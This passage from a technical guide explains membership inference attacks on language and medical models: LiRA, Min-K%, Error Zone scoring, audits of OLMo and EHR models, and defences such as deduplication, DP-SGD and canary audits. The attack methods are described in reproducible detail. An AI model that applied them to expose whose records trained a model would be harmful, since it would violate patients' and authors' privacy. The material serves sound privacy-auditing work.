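Near-duplicates, which are common in web text, also make it harder to distinguish members from non-members. A news agency's story might appear on 200 websites, so holding out one copy would leave 199 in the training data. Quotations and lightly edited versions are harder to find than exact copies.

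The developer also has to decide what counts as a record. Training code cuts text into *sequences* of a fixed length, which is 4,096 tokens for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). A *document*, such as a web page or a discharge letter, may fill part of a sequence or span several, and one author or patient may have hundreds of documents. Sequences are easiest to test because the training code already handles them, but questions about privacy and copyright usually concern documents and people.

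### The dispute over benchmarks

Early attacks on pretrained models seemed to work, and several reached AUCs of about 0.8, according to Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. The members in these tests usually dated from before the model's training cutoff and the non-members from after it. One popular attack, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a passage, such as the lowest 20%, because a passage the model hasn't seen should contain more tokens with very low probabilities.

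*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested such attacks on random splits, and most did barely better than guessing. Das and colleagues then used the blind classifiers described earlier to beat the published attacks on the older test sets.

Removing duplicates after the split can also make the groups differ, as in the earlier example of identical records. One benchmark drawn from the Pile, a public text collection, excluded validation text that overlapped heavily with the training data but kept duplicates within the validation text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckMIABench* that a classifier that only counted words had an AUC of up to 0.86 on some splits of this kind.

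Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the order of training. The developers of the Pythia models published their shuffled data order and many intermediate versions of each model. For the version saved at step 97,000, text from earlier steps counts as members and text from later steps as non-members, so membership depends only on the shuffle. Classifiers given only the text had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters did no better, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. The standard errors were about 0.013, so the test could have missed a true AUC of 0.52.

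Any developer who shuffles the training data and saves intermediate versions of the model can make the same split without further training. However, an attack on this split measures the leak from the intermediate version, and the finished model may leak more or less.

### LiRA on pretrained models

Near-chance results could mean that pretrained models leak very little, or that attacks without reference models are too weak to find the leak. Hayes and colleagues tried to settle this by running LiRA on a much larger scale than earlier studies. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on text from C4, a public collection of web pages. Their largest experiments used over 50 million sequences, while those studies had used fewer than 100,000.

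Each model was trained on a random half of a pool of sequences. Most attacks used 64 models trained on the target sequence (IN models) and 64 that were not (OUT models). Using more reference models improved the attacks, but with diminishing returns. Going from 128 to 256 IN models raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

In the main experiment, each model trained for one pass over a *compute-optimal* amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio comes from research on how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation.

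| Parameters | Training tokens, approximately | LiRA's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.2 billion | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 2.8 billion | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 6 billion | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 10 billion | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 12 billion | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 20 billion | 0.553 |

LiRA beat guessing at every model size, so these models leak membership, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues have no firm explanation for why the AUC rose and fell with size. Training settings may explain some of the variation. The model with 140 million parameters had an AUC of 0.678 in this experiment, but 0.573 after one pass over the training data in another with quite different learning rates. When all the models trained on the same 8.3 million sequences, the larger ones consistently had higher true positive rates.

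Training on the same text repeatedly made the attack more successful. Against a model with 44 million parameters, its AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the model's compute-optimal dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of that dataset, which used the same total number of tokens. Against the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes. At the lowest FPRs, though, the TPR was sometimes lower after later passes than after earlier ones, so the rise in AUC overstates how much easier it became to identify members with confidence.

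### Unstable decisions about single sequences

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether LiRA would classify a sequence the same way if the developer retrained the model. They trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same roughly 500,000 sequences, changing only the random seed that set their order. The AUC varied little between runs (mean 0.752, standard deviation 0.007), but many individual classifications changed.

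The *flip rate* is the probability that two of these 127 models lead to different decisions about the same sequence. If LiRA flags a sequence in a fraction q of the models, its flip rate is about 2q(1 − q), which peaks at 0.5 when q is one half. At an FPR of 2%, the decisions on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, meaning LiRA flagged each of these sequences in 52 to 75 of the models. At an FPR of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct detections were coin flips in this sense, and 42% had a flip rate of at least 0.4.

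A sequence with a high flip rate can still leak. If LiRA flags it in half of the models trained on it and in 2% of those trained without it, the leak is serious, even though nobody can predict which models will show it. If LiRA flags it in half of both groups, there is no leak. The flip rate can't distinguish these cases because all 127 models had the same members. To tell them apart, a developer would have to apply the same threshold to OUT models, which are trained without the sequence.

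Some of the instability probably comes from the changing order of the data. In a related experiment, LiRA was better at detecting sequences the model processed late in training, and the most exposed sequences also tended to be longer.

### Adding documents to a real training run

The largest model in those experiments trained on about 20 billion tokens. OLMo 2 1B has a similar number of parameters but trained on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a separate stage. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated this last stage with extra documents. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair at random. AI2 had already released a run of the same stage with the same data order. Only 0.2% of the training sequences differed between the two runs, so AI2's run shows how the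 model would have behaved without the added documents.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs of new documents, with one of each pair inserted once. Compared with its partner, an inserted document's tokens became about 2.2% more likely on average. How well an attack could use this depended on what it compared the model with:

| Comparison model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed to detect training on a collection |
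|---|---|---|
| None, using average log-probability | 0.519 | – |
| The model as it was before the last stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A run of the last stage with the data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| AI2's run with the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

The last column gives the number of pairs for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level.

Individual documents were still hard to identify. The attack identified only 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%, even with the best comparison model, which no outsider would have. Dividing each document's score by its estimated standard error raised this to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each source helped mainly with short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. With these thresholds and the original score, the attack identified 52% of those posts but only 5.5% of full-length research papers.

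Separate thresholds matter because the inserted documents also changed the model's predictions on similar text. Research papers that neither run had trained on became about 4.3% more likely per token, a larger change than the 2.3% from inserting a paper itself. A developer who compared inserted papers with non-members from another source could mistake this general shift for memorisation.

The attack did much better on documents that the researchers inserted several times. For research papers, the TPR at an FPR of 1% was 6% after one insertion, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of insertions.

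The documents' effect on the model also partly faded as training continued. Documents inserted in the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect to the end, while those inserted in the last sixth kept up to 82%. But the early documents' peak effect was almost four times as high, because the learning rate was higher then, so both groups ended up about equally detectable. With a different learning-rate schedule, the higher peak and the greater fading might not cancel out.

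Banaei and colleagues then put both models through OLMo's full instruction training, and 89% of the average effect remained, so developers can't rely on instruction training in place of a privacy defence.

Combining evidence from several documents makes membership much easier to detect. With AI2's run as the comparison, average scores distinguished groups of 20 members from groups of 20 non-members with an AUC of 0.990. An author with 20 documents in the training data might therefore be easy to detect even if no single document is, provided the tester has similar documents that the model didn't train on.

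### What follows for frontier-scale models

The largest models in both studies have about a billion parameters, and the AUCs that Hayes and colleagues found don't follow a trend that can be extrapolated to a frontier model. Their LiRA result isn't an upper limit for such a model either, because more parameters, repeated text and a different training recipe could each change the result.

A near-chance result from the loss attack or Min-K% isn't evidence that a large model is safe. On the OLMo pairs, both attacks had AUCs below 0.53, but an attack that used a good comparison model reached 0.767 on the same documents. Dodd and colleagues could predict LiRA's results on GPT-2 models from the loss attack's AUC, but only after fitting a line to the results of full attacks.

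A developer could still copy the design of Banaei and colleagues without repeating all of pretraining, by running only the last stage a second time. OLMo's last stage used about 1% of all its training tokens, so a second run would take little compute compared with the whole project. This test would measure only leakage of data from that stage. To test earlier text, the developer could save intermediate versions of the model and split the data by training order. In either test, it makes sense to look separately at documents that occur several times and at people who contributed many documents.

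### Testing a fine-tuned model

Most developers with sensitive text *fine-tune* an existing model rather than pretrain one, which means they train it further on a smaller dataset, such as a hospital's discharge letters. Fine-tuning usually leaks more than pretraining because each letter has a larger influence on the model and is often used several times in training. Testing a fine-tuned model is also easier. The *base model*, the version before fine-tuning, was normally not trained on the letters, so developers can use it as a reference model without having to train a separate one.

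A hospital could test its model as follows:

1. Remove near-duplicates, then assign whole patients at random to training, tuning or a held-out group of non-members. Aim for about 10,000 letters each from members and non-members.
2. Keep an exact copy of the base model. If the base model's developer might have trained on some of the letters, leave those out of the test.
3. Fine-tune the model, save a copy after each epoch and record how often each passage occurred. A paragraph that doctors pasted into four letters goes through training 12 times in three epochs.
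4. Run every letter through the base model and each saved copy, and store the log-probability of every token.
5. Calculate the two scores described below, combine them for each patient, and report the TPR at FPRs of 1% and 0.1% for each epoch.
6. Repeat the fine-tuning with at least two other random seeds.

Both scores start from the change in each token's log-probability:

$$\delta_t = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_t) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x_t)$$

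The first score, the *reference ratio*, is the average of δ over the whole letter. The second is the *Error Zone* score of Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*. It uses only the set E of tokens where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong, and divides the total increase by the total decrease:

$$\text{EZ} = \frac{\sum_{t \in E}\max(\delta_t, 0)}{\sum_{t \in E}\max(-\delta_t, 0)}$$

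Suppose a letter names a rare drug. The base model gives it a probability of 0.1% and the fine-tuned model gives it 1%, though both rank a common drug first. For this token, δ is log 10, or 2.3. If the changes for the other wrongly guessed tokens are 0.7, −0.4 and −0.6, the score is (2.3 + 0.7)/(0.4 + 0.6) = 3. Tokens that the model guesses correctly often had a high probability before fine-tuning too, so they reveal less.

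Ilić and colleagues tested this attack on GPT-2 fine-tuned for up to three epochs, using the version with the lowest loss on separate text. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 66.3% of members on Wikipedia text, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack. At a rate of 0.1%, it identified 14.0%. Choosing the version this way did not prevent the model from leaking membership information.

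The fine-tuning method made a large difference. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small *adapter*, a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to each selected weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, a rank of 16 means training 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million. These were the TPRs at an FPR of 1% on news articles from the XSum dataset:

| Model | All weights trained | LoRA |
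|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA leaked far less in each case, but it isn't reliably safe. On another news dataset, the attack identified 46.7% of the examples used to fine-tune a Llama 2 model with LoRA. A developer comparing the two methods should also check that the models perform equally well on new text, because a model can leak less simply because it learned less from its training data.

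Researchers keep publishing better attacks. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports detection rates two to three times those of existing methods. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) collects fifteen attacks for adapter-based models, including six that it improves by using the base model as a reference. Several of these attacks take little extra work once the hospital has stored the token probabilities.

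The result can also change a lot from one training run to the next. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on clinical notes with three random seeds. The reference ratio had an AUC of 0.868 with one seed and 0.807 and 0.809 with the others. Resampling the test records suggested an error of only about 0.002, so an interval from a single run would have been much too narrow to cover the differences between seeds. The five attacks ranked in the same order with every seed.

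A weak attack can make a clinical model look safe. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested Llemr, which answers questions about health records. The loss attack had an AUC of 0.539 and identified 1.46% of members at an FPR of 1%. Rewording the questions and answers hardly changed these results, so the faint signal didn't depend on the exact text. But these attacks used only the fine-tuned model's probabilities, and comparing those probabilities with a reference model's would have been a stronger test.

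The base model isn't a perfect reference either, because fine-tuning on discharge letters also makes other discharge letters more likely, some more than others. Models fine-tuned on different patients' letters would show how much each letter's likelihood rises when it isn't in the training data. This is practical for small models. Each of the main fine-tuning runs by Ilić and colleagues, including the evaluation, took under an hour on one graphics processor, so 128 reference models for LiRA would take about five days at most.

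### When an extraction test says more

A language model generates text, so the developer also needs to know whether that text would reveal private details to someone who doesn't already have the record.

Success at membership inference doesn't imply success at extracting training text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 sequences with the highest LiRA scores against one model, of which 713 were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each sequence and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. The highest probability was 0.7%, and most were below 10⁻⁴³, so an attacker could detect membership but had almost no chance of recovering the text.

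A membership test can miss a privacy risk when the same secret appears in many training documents. For example, if the access code for a hospital's medicine store appears in 500 letters in the training data, leaving out one letter hardly changes the model. A membership test on that letter therefore finds nothing, but the model may still reveal the code to anyone who asks about the medicine store.

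An extraction test is therefore more informative when the content is sensitive but membership isn't, as with a model trained on the records of everyone who visited a large hospital. If membership itself is sensitive, as it is for SCORPIO's cancer patients, a membership test is more informative. Membership tests can also detect memorisation that is too weak to produce a recognisable passage.

### A worked example with health-record models

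Some models train on medical codes instead of sentences. Each patient is a sequence of diagnoses, drugs and test results, and the model predicts what comes next. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* proposes six tests for these models and tries them on EHRMamba2, trained on public hospital records from the MIMIC-IV dataset:

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
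| Trajectory | Give the model part of a member's record and compare its continuation with the real one | Longer prompts gave closer matches, but the best were mostly routine lab results |
| Sensitive diagnosis | Remove codes for a stigmatised condition from the prompt and count how often the model generates them | AUC for substance abuse rose from 0.62 with age alone to 0.75 with 50 codes |
| Probing | Train a classifier to find sensitive diagnoses in the model's internal summary of a patient | AUC of about 0.5 |
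| Membership | Compare the least likely tokens for 10,000 patients | No significant difference |
| Perturbation | Change the patient's age and see whether the sensitive prediction persists | In the examples shown, predictions were similar at nearby ages |
| Subgroups | Repeat the tests for patients over 85 and those with unique codes | Two rare codes led to sensitive predictions, but both codes already implied the condition |

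Memorisation is difficult to distinguish from medical knowledge. One prompt included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model often predicted HIV, as a doctor might. Another described a 48-year-old with a history of falls, and the model generated a diagnosis of alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations. That case failed the sensitive-diagnosis test, but falls are more common among people who drink heavily, so the prediction may not have come from that patient's record. The perturbation test doesn't fully resolve this, because the risk of many conditions changes with age.

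Comparing members with non-members helps much more. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model on 228,508 patients from the same database and ran each test on both the training patients and held-out patients. Longer prompts improved the model's accuracy at reconstructing the next 100 codes for both groups, and its accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points higher for members.

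Researchers tested the model on the records of 300 members and 300 non-members with depression. They gave it just enough of each record to identify the patient uniquely, leaving out the diagnosis. The version with the lowest validation loss generated the diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for members and 16.8% for non-members. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.6 to +1.6 points, so a small leak remains possible. The diagnosis may also come too late in some records for the generated text to reach it.

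The study's most sensitive test used *canaries*, which are planted data unrelated to the rest. The researchers trained a second model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Medical knowledge can't predict a random label, so any success above chance at recovering members' labels has to come from memorisation. The AUC was 0.549 for members and 0.500 for held-out patients, which indicates a weak but real leak.

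To check that the test could detect a strong leak, they overfitted a model on only 1,000 patients. This model recovered members' labels almost perfectly and did no better than chance on everyone else's. A developer should run a similar positive control before trusting a reassuring result. Even then, the canary test measures how well the second model retains a random label, which may differ from how much clinical information the original model reveals.

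## Choosing a defence and testing it

A developer who finds a leak has to decide what to change. The best choice depends on how many people the leak affects and what an attacker needs to exploit it:

| Test result | What to try first |
|---|---|
| The attack works on many members, and the model does much better on training data than on new data | Regularisation, early stopping or a smaller model |
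| The attack is near chance overall but identifies a few people almost every time | Correcting labels and removing repeated records, then differentially private training |
| The attack works with exact probabilities but not with the outputs users will get | Coarser outputs, if the weights will stay private |
| Membership is sensitive and outsiders will have the weights | Differentially private training |

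### Regularisation, early stopping and the type of model

*Regularisation* changes training so that the model fits individual records less closely. For example, weight decay keeps the weights small, and data augmentation alters each picture so that the model rarely trains on the same version twice. These measures can improve accuracy as well as privacy, as they did for the CIFAR-10 models that Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues trained.

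*Early stopping* ends training when the loss on separate tuning data stops falling. It can prevent the model from memorising unusual records, such as an oddly coloured frog in CIFAR-10, but it can also keep the model from learning about rare diseases.

Neither measure limits how much one record can influence the model, and the medical audit found highly exposed patients despite such precautions. A defence can also increase the privacy risk for a few people, as adversarial regularisation did in the tests by Song and Mittal. Any test of these measures therefore has to include the patient-level audit.

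A smaller model has less capacity to memorise, but it may also be less accurate. It is still worth trying, because the larger models in the medical audit exposed more patients and weren't always better at diagnosis. Changing the type of model is less predictable, since each type can leak in its own way:

| Type of model | How it can leak |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | It has few parameters, but each record shifts them a little. Researchers still identified groups of patients in the training data of LORIS, a model of this type. |
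| Decision trees | A deep tree can have a branch that contains a single patient. Requiring more patients in each branch reduces this. |
| Support vector machine | The boundary between classes depends directly on the training records closest to it. |
| Neural network | It can memorise unusual or wrongly labelled records, especially if it is large or trains on them many times. |
| Tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN | It needs the labelled training table to make predictions, so anyone who copies the whole system gets the records too. |

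A simple model isn't automatically safe, and its settings can matter as much as its type. The developer should compare the trained candidates themselves.

### Coarser outputs and restricted access

Rounding the probabilities or showing only the diagnosis requires no retraining. It gives users less detail, though, and a doctor may want to know whether the model's confidence was 60% or 95%.

Rounding probabilities to whole percentages mainly helps the people who were least at risk. In the LiRA example, the typical X-ray had an average φ of 7.0 across IN models and 6.8 across OUT models. These values correspond to probabilities of 99.91% and 99.89%, which both round to 100%. The exposed X-ray had averages of 6.0 and 2.0, or 99.8% and 88%, and rounding barely changes that difference.

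Showing only the diagnosis would usually hide whether the model trained on the X-ray, because models would give the same answer either way. But an attacker can add more and more noise to the X-ray until the diagnosis changes, which tends to take more noise if the model trained on it. Such *label-only* attacks need many queries. For the wrongly labelled X-ray described earlier, though, one query may be enough, because only models trained on it are likely to call it "healthy".

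Logins, contracts and query limits restrict access without changing the model, so they don't affect its accuracy, but the model can still leak. A limit of 100 queries a day slows down someone who wants to reconstruct the model or test everyone in a city, but it hardly affects someone who wants to test one neighbour. These restrictions also stop working if an employee copies the weights or the hospital later installs the model on customers' machines, so the hospital should know how much the model leaks without them.

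### Removing repeated records and exposed people

Removing accidental copies of a record is usually worthwhile because repetition makes the record much easier to detect, as the OLMo experiment showed. Deduplication also takes little compute and rarely harms accuracy.

But removing near-duplicates can raise the measured risk to the records that remain. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and found that LiRA became much better at detecting whether some of the remaining pictures had been used in training. Previously, the OUT models for these pictures had been trained on near-duplicates of them, which hid the effect of leaving out the pictures themselves. For the five pictures whose risk rose most, removing one or two near-duplicates raised the attacker's advantage by an average of 42 percentage points.

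Whether this is a real increase depends on whose record the near-copy was. If it belonged to the same patient, the patient was exposed all along and the earlier test missed it. If it belonged to someone else, the near-copy gave the patient some protection. Copying a record on purpose doesn't provide this protection, because the copies enter the training data together. The attacker then distinguishes two copies from none, which is easier than distinguishing one from none.

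Deleting the most exposed records reduces privacy risk less than expected. Carlini and colleagues' main experiment trained 200,000 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10, ranked the 50,000 pictures by how often LiRA classified them correctly, and removed the 5,000 most exposed. LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.01% had been 1.5%. If the risk to the remaining pictures had stayed the same, the TPR would have fallen to 0.1%, but after retraining it was 0.6%. Removing the most exposed pictures had made some of the others more exposed, which Carlini and colleagues call the *privacy onion effect*.

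They ruled out several other explanations. Removing 5,000 random pictures, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack about as strong as before, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause. Noise in the ranking wasn't the cause either, because two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 pictures. Replacing the deleted pictures with 5,000 unrelated, randomly labelled ones didn't protect the rest, which counts against the idea that deletion frees up capacity for the model to memorise other records.

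The effect seems to be local. Removing ten carefully chosen pictures raised the attack's accuracy on one similar picture from 66% to 81%. A support vector machine illustrates why this can happen. If the developer deletes the records closest to the boundary and retrains, other records become the closest.

The hospital therefore has to audit everyone again after deleting the records of its 200 most exposed patients, and it may have lost its only examples of some rare diseases. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital has to delete their data, but the retrained model may likewise expose someone with a similar X-ray who was safe before.

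### How differentially private training works

*DP-SGD*, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, limits the influence of every record during training. In ordinary training, each record has a *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to lower the loss on that record. The algorithm averages the gradients of a small batch of records, adjusts the weights and repeats. DP-SGD, in the form set out in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), modifies this as follows:

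1. Draw a random batch, with each record having the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate each record's gradient separately.
3. Clip the gradients: if a gradient's length is greater than a limit C, scale it down to C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every coordinate. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σC.
5. Divide by the expected batch size B and update the weights.
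6. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop when the total reaches the chosen ε.

With learning rate η and gradients g, one update of the weights θ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i}g_i\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

Suppose C is 1. A typical X-ray with a gradient of length 0.5 keeps its full influence, while a wrongly labelled one with a gradient of length 20 loses 95% of it. Removing either X-ray changes the sum by at most 1. If σ is also 1, the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. Ordinary training sometimes clips the average gradient to keep learning stable, but that doesn't limit any one record's share of the average.

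Step 6 needs care because every update reveals a little more about the training data. Adding up the ε of each of thousands of updates would give a total too large to be useful. The *moments accountant*, introduced in the same paper, instead tracks the probability distribution of the total privacy loss, which gives a much smaller provable ε for the same training run. Random batches reduce the total further, because an attacker doesn't know which updates used a particular record.

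The guarantee covers whatever unit the algorithm clips. To protect each patient, not just each X-ray, the hospital should sample whole patients and clip the combined gradient of each patient's X-rays.

DP-SGD has several costs:

- **Accuracy.** Noise and clipping both make learning harder. A larger batch helps, because the amount of noise stays the same while the number of gradients grows. But it also raises each record's chance of inclusion, which uses up more privacy per update.
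- **Computing time.** Ordinary software calculates one gradient for the whole batch. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), calculating them record by record is the slowest part of DP-SGD, and some software handles only one record at a time.
- **Tuning.** Results depend heavily on the clipping limit, noise level, learning rate and batch size. Each trial on real patients also uses up some privacy, so it is better to tune on public data.
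- **Fairness.** The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) warns that DP-SGD can amplify existing biases. A pattern that only a few patients share is easily lost in the noise, so accuracy may fall most for rare diseases and small groups.

Training with differential privacy can reduce accuracy only modestly. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes a small language model trained on text containing one canary. The best of seven versions trained with differential privacy had a test loss only 10% higher than the best version trained without it, and did not memorise the canary.

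### What epsilon says about an attack

Differential privacy limits an attacker's TPR to e^ε × FPR + δ, as shown earlier. Swapping the two datasets in the definition gives a second limit, which matters when ε is large:

$$\text{TPR} \le 1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\text{FPR}-\delta)$$

The lower of the two applies. The table shows what this means when δ is too small to matter. The last two columns show how certain an attacker could become about one person, starting from a 50% or a 1% chance that the person is a member:

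| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 97% |

An attacker can learn very little about anyone at ε = 1, but at ε = 8 there is almost no limit on what they could learn. Any real protection at ε = 8 therefore depends on attacks in practice being weaker than the worst case.

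The inequality also works backwards. An attack's measured success rules out any ε below

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

A TPR of 4% at an FPR of 0.1% gives ln(40), or about 3.7. If these rates came from 400 of 10,000 members and 10 of 10,000 non-members, the TPR could be as low as 3.6% and the FPR as high as 0.18%, which would lower the figure to about 3.0. The calculation also works with rates pooled over many records, because the average satisfies the inequality if every record does.

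A result of 3.7 means that the training procedure's ε is at least 3.7, and it may be higher. A model trained without noise has no guaranteed ε, even if the attack does badly.

### Why attacks usually fall short of the limit

Attacks on models trained with differential privacy often do much worse than the limit allows. The main reason is that the guarantee assumes an extremely powerful attacker. Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023), in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, compare this attacker with the one in the membership game:

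| | Attacker assumed by differential privacy | Attacker in the membership game |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the training data | Can choose all of it, or leave it empty | Can't change it |
| Record to detect | Any record, however extreme | A record from the same population as the training data |
| Model | Knows its weights and training settings | The same |

The usual calculation of ε for DP-SGD also assumes that the attacker sees every noisy update, but most outsiders have access only to the finished model. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) simulated attackers with different powers. The strongest matched the theoretical limit, so a better proof could not give DP-SGD a much stronger guarantee against such an attacker. Attackers with realistic restrictions did much worse.

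Leemann and colleagues therefore propose a weaker guarantee that covers only the membership game and needs less noise, or sometimes none. That could suit a hospital where outsiders can't add records. But the guarantee averages over people drawn from the population, so an unusual patient's risk can still be much higher than the guaranteed limit.

A developer can rely only partly on the gap between the formal privacy guarantee and what attacks achieve in practice. If a strong attack fails on a model with an ε of 8, that is useful evidence about today's attackers, but it doesn't guarantee that future ones will fail. If the model's weights will be public and membership in its training data is sensitive, the formal guarantee should be strong enough on its own.

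### Individual privacy budgets

ε and δ describe only part of a person's risk. They fix one point on the curve of possible trade-offs between TPR and FPR, and two systems with the same values can have different curves. Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy Depends on Others* that this causes a problem for *individual differential privacy*, in which each person has their own ε.

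When people choose their own ε, one method includes those with a small ε in fewer training batches and everyone else in more, which keeps the average batch the same size. If each patient would normally be in 1% of batches, and 80% of patients choose strong protection and are in only 0.5%, the other 20% have to be in 3%. The method sets the noise so that everyone's chosen ε still holds, but the rest of each person's privacy curve changes. In one calculation, an attacker's highest possible advantage against people with an ε of 8 ranged from 0.15 to 0.4, depending on what other people had chosen.

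LiRA detected the effect in nine of ten experiments. Kaiser and colleagues then simulated a deliberate attack on a model trained on credit-card records. Everyone except the target lowered their ε from 32 to 4, which made about 62% of the targets more vulnerable, although the targets' privacy guarantees still held. The size of the effect may differ in other systems, because the researchers chose an unusually small δ to make it easier to measure, and an ε of 32 is already very weak protection.

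One proposal would add a third number to the guarantee to limit how far a person's curve can move from the curve in a system where everyone has the same ε. Another method, which gives each person their own clipping limit, reduced the effect about tenfold. A hospital can avoid the problem by giving every patient the same ε.

### A language model trained with differential privacy

Google pretrained *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with a billion parameters, entirely with DP-SGD. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. No attack on a single sequence can therefore have a TPR above about 0.74% at an FPR of 0.1%.

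The guarantee is weaker for documents and people than for single sequences. A long document can span several sequences, and some documents could appear up to seven times in the training data. Each copy counts as a separate record, so a sequence with seven copies could have an ε of 14 in the worst case. A secret that appears on hundreds of web pages has practically no formal protection.

Each update used about 518,000 sequences, to keep the noise small compared with the gradients. Google shortened the sequences to make such large batches affordable. The resulting model was much less capable than a recent model of the same size:

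| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without DP | GPT-2 1.5B, without DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google estimates that VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe.

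Google also gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. The model produced no exact or close matches, while every earlier Gemma model had produced some. A model can pass this kind of extraction test and still leak membership, so the formal guarantee is the stronger evidence here.

A hospital that fine-tunes VaultGemma on discharge letters needs DP-SGD for that stage too, because the privacy guarantee from pretraining doesn't cover the letters. Using DP-SGD only for fine-tuning protects the letters but not the text used to train the base model.

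### Canary audits and one-run audits

A mistake in the code can invalidate a differential privacy guarantee, for example if the software clips gradients after averaging them. An audit can catch this. If an attack shows that ε is at least 3 and the developer has claimed 1, the code or the calculation is wrong.

Audits often use canaries because ordinary records may be too easy for a defence to hide. For an image classifier, a canary might be a picture with a deliberately wrong label. The traditional audit trains many models with the canary and many without it, then counts the attack's hits and false alarms. Even a perfect attack needs many models to show a large ε. If the attack makes no mistakes on 1,000 models of each kind, the 95% confidence intervals still allow a false positive rate as high as 0.37%, so the audit can't show an ε above about 5.6.

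Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the many models with many canaries:

1. Create perhaps 1,000 canaries and toss a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. Train one model.
3. Give every canary a membership score.
4. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were left out. Make no guess about the rest.
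5. Count the correct guesses and calculate the smallest ε that could explain them.

When δ is zero, differential privacy limits the chance of a correct guess to e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If 90 of 100 guesses are correct, the estimate of ε is ln(90/10), or about 2.2. The 95% interval for the success rate starts at 82%, which gives a lower bound on ε of about 1.5. If all 100 guesses were correct, the lower bound would still be only about 3.3.

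One-run audits can therefore miss much of the leak. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) notes that they can underestimate ε even for the simple addition of normally distributed noise with the best settings. More canaries allow more guesses, but because the canaries all affect the same model, they can make one another harder to detect. Jälkö and colleagues call the reliability of one-run audits fundamentally limited, and add that real records may be more or less vulnerable than canaries.

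To narrow the gap, *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) uses a stronger attack to score the canaries. It also describes a variant that puts canaries into small sets, trains on one from each set, and has the auditor guess which one was used. Both kinds of audit require only the ability to add training records and query the finished model.

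Canaries with wrong labels can also make a model less accurate, so the hospital would probably train a separate copy of the model with them. Attacking that copy tests the training procedure, not the exact model the hospital releases.

### Five defences under stronger attacks

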